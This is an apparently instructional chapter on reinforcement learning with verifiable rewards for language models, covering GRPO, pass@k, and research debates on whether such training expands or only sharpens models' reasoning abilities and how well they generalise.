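A language model writes text one token at a time, so it fits the same framework as an agent in a maze. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token to the end. For mathematics and programming, engineers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a complete solution, then a program checks the answer or runs the code and gives a reward of 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't.

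A language model can't change its prompt, so a new problem is unreachable in the same way as a new maze. Its mistakes stay in the text it reads at every later step, so errors can compound too. The main difference is the starting policy. An Atari agent usually starts with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text during pretraining. Without pretraining, it would write random tokens and almost never earn a reward.

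### When every attempt fails

Many RLVR experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ solutions, often 8 or 16, and solution $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If every solution in the group fails, every reward equals the average, and the group gives the model nothing to learn from. The same happens if they all succeed.

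If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculates that a group of eight has no correct solution 43.0% of the time when $p$ is 10%, 92.3% when $p$ is 1% and 98.4% when $p$ is 0.2%. A problem that the model never solves in many samples is therefore like the long combination lock. The model has high regret on a training task because it never finds the reward, so this is a learning failure.

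### Two kinds of training data

A language model's training support depends on both its pretraining text and the problems later used for reinforcement learning. Engineers know which problems they used, but outside researchers seldom know what was in the pretraining text. A test problem meant to be new may have appeared there with a full solution, so the model could score well on it from memory. If the model scores badly, that doesn't show whether the problem was unfamiliar.

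One way to avoid this is to invent tasks that are unlikely to be in any pretraining text. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this for DELTA, a benchmark of generated programming problems. Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers wrote a new programming language for the factories and designed new puzzles. They argue that no model could have seen either, and that the original game's solutions existed only as images on old websites.

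The puzzles are based on established ideas, though the puzzles themselves and their language may be new. The researchers compare the factories to finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science. In one family of puzzles, the task is to build a factory that accepts any tape containing a given pattern, a common textbook exercise. A model that solves it may have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language.

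### What pass@k measures

Much of the debate about RLVR turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct, averaged over problems. It is the quantity that Sun, Simchowitz and Song used to measure the coverage of robot policies, $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem with success probability $p$. In practice, researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and use the estimate

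$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four samples is correct, the estimate of pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 0.5, because half of all possible pairs include the correct sample.

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves an easy problem with probability 0.4 and a hard one with probability 0.02. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.001.

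| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| After | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but much worse for a system that can check 256 answers. It can still solve the hard problems, but it needs about 20 times as many attempts on average.

### The case that training only sharpens

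*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better on a single attempt, but the base models, which had not had this training, caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts $k$ grew. The paper concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning.

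The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model was trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
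| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

These results also include an ordinary generalisation gap. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the gap grew from 1 point to 14. Pass@256 on new problems had fallen by less than 1 point (about seven problems) by step 150, and by about 43 problems by step 450. In a comparison of six algorithms, three scored slightly higher than the base model on this measure. The loss seems to depend a lot on how long training lasts.

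Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve at all. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, another base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

A correct answer in mathematics can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model's solutions included at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems. The researchers also reported that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

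Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled on a stronger model's written solutions beat the base model at every $k$. The same network can therefore learn to solve more problems, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain why RLVR failed to expand the set of problems it could solve.

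### Does a falling curve rule out new abilities?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in average pass@256 can hide newly solved problems if the model stops solving others at the same time. One success in eight attempts at a problem suggests a success rate of 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of $1-(7/8)^{256}$, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can change the network in ways that make it worse at other problems.

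In one study, researchers trained a mathematics model for 20 passes through its data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This probably works because their set-up gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so the model can learn to avoid them even if it has no correct answer to copy.

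One success in eight attempts doesn't always mean that a problem is nearly solved. A problem with a 0.2% success rate will sometimes produce a success in a group of eight, but its pass@256 is only 40%. Some of the newly solved problems could also be due to chance. At the same success rate, a model has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a second batch of 256 with no further training. Running a second batch on the base model would show how many problems appear to become solvable without any training.

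Zhou handles the selection problem by using one batch of base-model samples to sort the problems and another to score them. After ordinary GRPO, the model stopped solving some problems that the base model had solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Zhou's remedy is to skip the reward update on any problem that the base model does not solve in eight attempts, and instead keep the model close to its original behaviour on those problems. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO over three training runs. The remedy is almost the opposite of training only on problems with no success, but both limit how much training on easier problems harms performance on harder ones.

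Other policies can lose coverage in the same way. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) score several attempts together by multiplying their average return by a measure of how much the attempts differ. Policies trained on this score solved more starting configurations in small grid worlds and a test of algorithmic creativity.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, attributing new abilities to greater reliability on individual steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 consecutive steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but a problem that was impractical to solve by repeated sampling now takes about eight attempts on average.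 The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as new.

### From no successes to nearly all

DELTA tests separately whether a model can learn a task it always fails before training and whether the skill transfers. For the first test, Sun and colleagues used Manufactoria puzzles about finding a pattern in a tape, 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a pass@128 of zero. If the researchers took 128 samples for every test puzzle, the model's average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

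Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, made no progress. The researchers then tried the following two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward soon levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every case.
2. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

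Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 attempts in total. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, the model would find a complete solution about once every 13 steps. The first stage may have helped mainly by making successes just common enough for the second stage to reinforce.

The original failure was therefore a learning failure that a better reward could fix, since the network was large enough and the training puzzles were the same. A better reward was not enough on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of test cases passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Easier puzzles could replace the first stage, but only if they were similar in structure to the target puzzles. Practice on matching patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practice on comparing numbers, which was about equally difficult, did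 not.

For the second test, the researchers trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training set had 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication such as gravity or a rotating container. After training, the model solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% of slightly harder ones and less than 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none. On problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly, its success rate stayed near zero.

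The drop in scores on harder problems could be due to distribution shift, the difficulty of the problems, or both. Training a copy of the model directly on the hardest problems would help separate these causes.

### Same recall, different transfer

Models trained by different methods can score the same on the training problems and still generalise differently. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a four-billion-parameter model on 64 programming problems by supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning in which the model copies reference solutions, and another on the same problems by GRPO. They took versions with about the same score on the original problems and tested them on four increasingly distant variants. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

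| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems, in Python | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Same problems, in C++ | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Same tasks with a new story | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Different problems with similar algorithms | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Unpaired recent problems | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The scores in the first row are equal, so a learning failure is unlikely to explain the differences in the other rows. When the language changed to C++, 17.6% of the supervised model's programs failed to compile on average over training, compared with 5.5% of the reinforcement learning model's. The researchers think the supervised model had learned surface patterns from the Python solutions.

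However, the advantage may not come from reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, only 6.8% of its C++ programs failed to compile. Its C++ success rate was still almost the same as that of the model trained on reference solutions, so compile errors can't be the main reason for the gap in the second row. Training the model on its own solutions did help with the more distant variants.

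The new stories give clearer evidence of a shortcut. Supervised fine-tuning made the model choose the wrong algorithm less often on the original problems, but most of this improvement disappeared when the story changed, so the model seems to have relied on the wording. The reinforcement-learning model kept most of its improvement.

The differences in the last two rows depend on the size of the training set. With 256 training problems instead of 64, the methods performed about equally on the two most distant variants. Faster learning didn't guarantee better transfer. GRPO with hints reached the same score on the training problems as GRPO without hints in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but did worse on distant problems.

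### Sixteen prompts, thousands of states

The number of prompts can be a poor measure of how many states a model trains on, because each token it writes creates a new state. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, using a method close to DAgger. A student model writes solutions, and a stronger teacher model supplies a target for the next token at every point. The student therefore gets a training signal even when its answer is wrong, unlike in RLVR.

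The researchers sorted states from a run on about 17,000 mathematics problems into 200 clusters, using the teacher's internal representation of each state. They then measured another run's state coverage as the share of these clusters it reached. A run on one problem reached 71.5% of the clusters in 300 steps and raised accuracy from 59.1% to 66.9%, while training on the full dataset raised it to 70.8%. With 16 problems, coverage rose to 98.9% and accuracy matched that of the full-dataset run.

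The variety of the problems mattered as well as their number. Sixteen problems with different meanings gave much higher coverage and accuracy than 16 similar ones. Another experiment varied only the number of different solutions the student trained on, keeping the prompt and the number of updates fixed. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions, which supports the view that training on a broader range of states causes the improvement.

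The 98.9% coverage figure counts a cluster as covered after one visit, and each cluster may contain very different texts, so the figure doesn't show that the student saw nearly every state in the full run. The result also may not apply to RLVR. In a comparison on the same single problem, RLVR's signal faded once the model solved that problem on nearly every attempt, while the teacher kept supplying corrections. Over 1,000 steps, distillation improved accuracy more than twice as much as RLVR did.

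### Varied solutions before reinforcement learning

Varied training text can also help a model find rewards later. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected two equally large sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and the other with similar sequences. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo3-7B, an open model, on each set and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on 384 kinds of puzzle.

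On the 321 kinds of problem absent from fine-tuning, the model trained on varied solutions had a pass@8 16.9 percentage points higher than the other model's. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed and missed only 53 that the other solved. Both models had practised the 321 kinds during reinforcement learning, so the gain on them is better evidence that varied solutions help a model learn from reward than that they help with unfamiliar tasks. However, the advantage did extend to puzzles harder than any in training.

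A likely reason is that the varied solutions gave GRPO more groups containing both successes and failures. The chance of such a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose one model solves each problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but with $G = 8$ the first produces a mixed group 99% of the time and the second never does. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of the 64 mathematics problems in a separate check, compared with 46.9% for the other model. The difference is only five problems, so the explanation is less certain than the improvement.

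The main comparison also used single training runs, and its set of similar solutions was deliberately narrow, which makes the benefit look larger than an engineer should expect. But on three public datasets, the researchers' method for selecting varied solutions had a higher average score than random selection in every comparison.

### Which controls carry over

Restarting from chosen states works particularly well for language models. The prompt and the text so far are the whole state, so an engineer can cut off a failed solution at any token and sample new endings from there. If the model uses tools, the engineer must also restore any files or other outside data the model changed.

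Scoring each training problem separately is also practical and shows which problems never produce a reward. Held-out problems can measure the generalisation gap relative to the reinforcement-learning data, but they can't show whether the model saw similar problems in pretraining. Newly invented tasks reduce that uncertainty.

Retraining on the test condition is harder with language models, because starting from scratch would mean repeating pretraining, which few researchers can afford. They can instead start from the same pretrained model, as in the earlier comparison between training on a benchmark's training questions and training on its test questions. A low score would still be hard to interpret. With ordinary GRPO alone, the Manufactoria puzzles would have seemed unlearnable, but changing the reward was enough for the model to learn them.

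Joint training is easier, at least for small models. Fu and colleagues trained one student model on mathematics, programming and following instructions together. It averaged 52.8, compared with 53.8 for three students that each specialised in one area, so the network could handle all three with little loss in performance.

Tests that vary the size of the network are the most confounded, since models of different sizes often differ in their pretraining too. Distillation can test capacity with less compute. If a network can learn to solve a problem from a stronger model's solutions, it is large enough to represent a solution. But those solutions also contain information that the smaller network might never have found through its own attempts, so success in distillation doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have worked.
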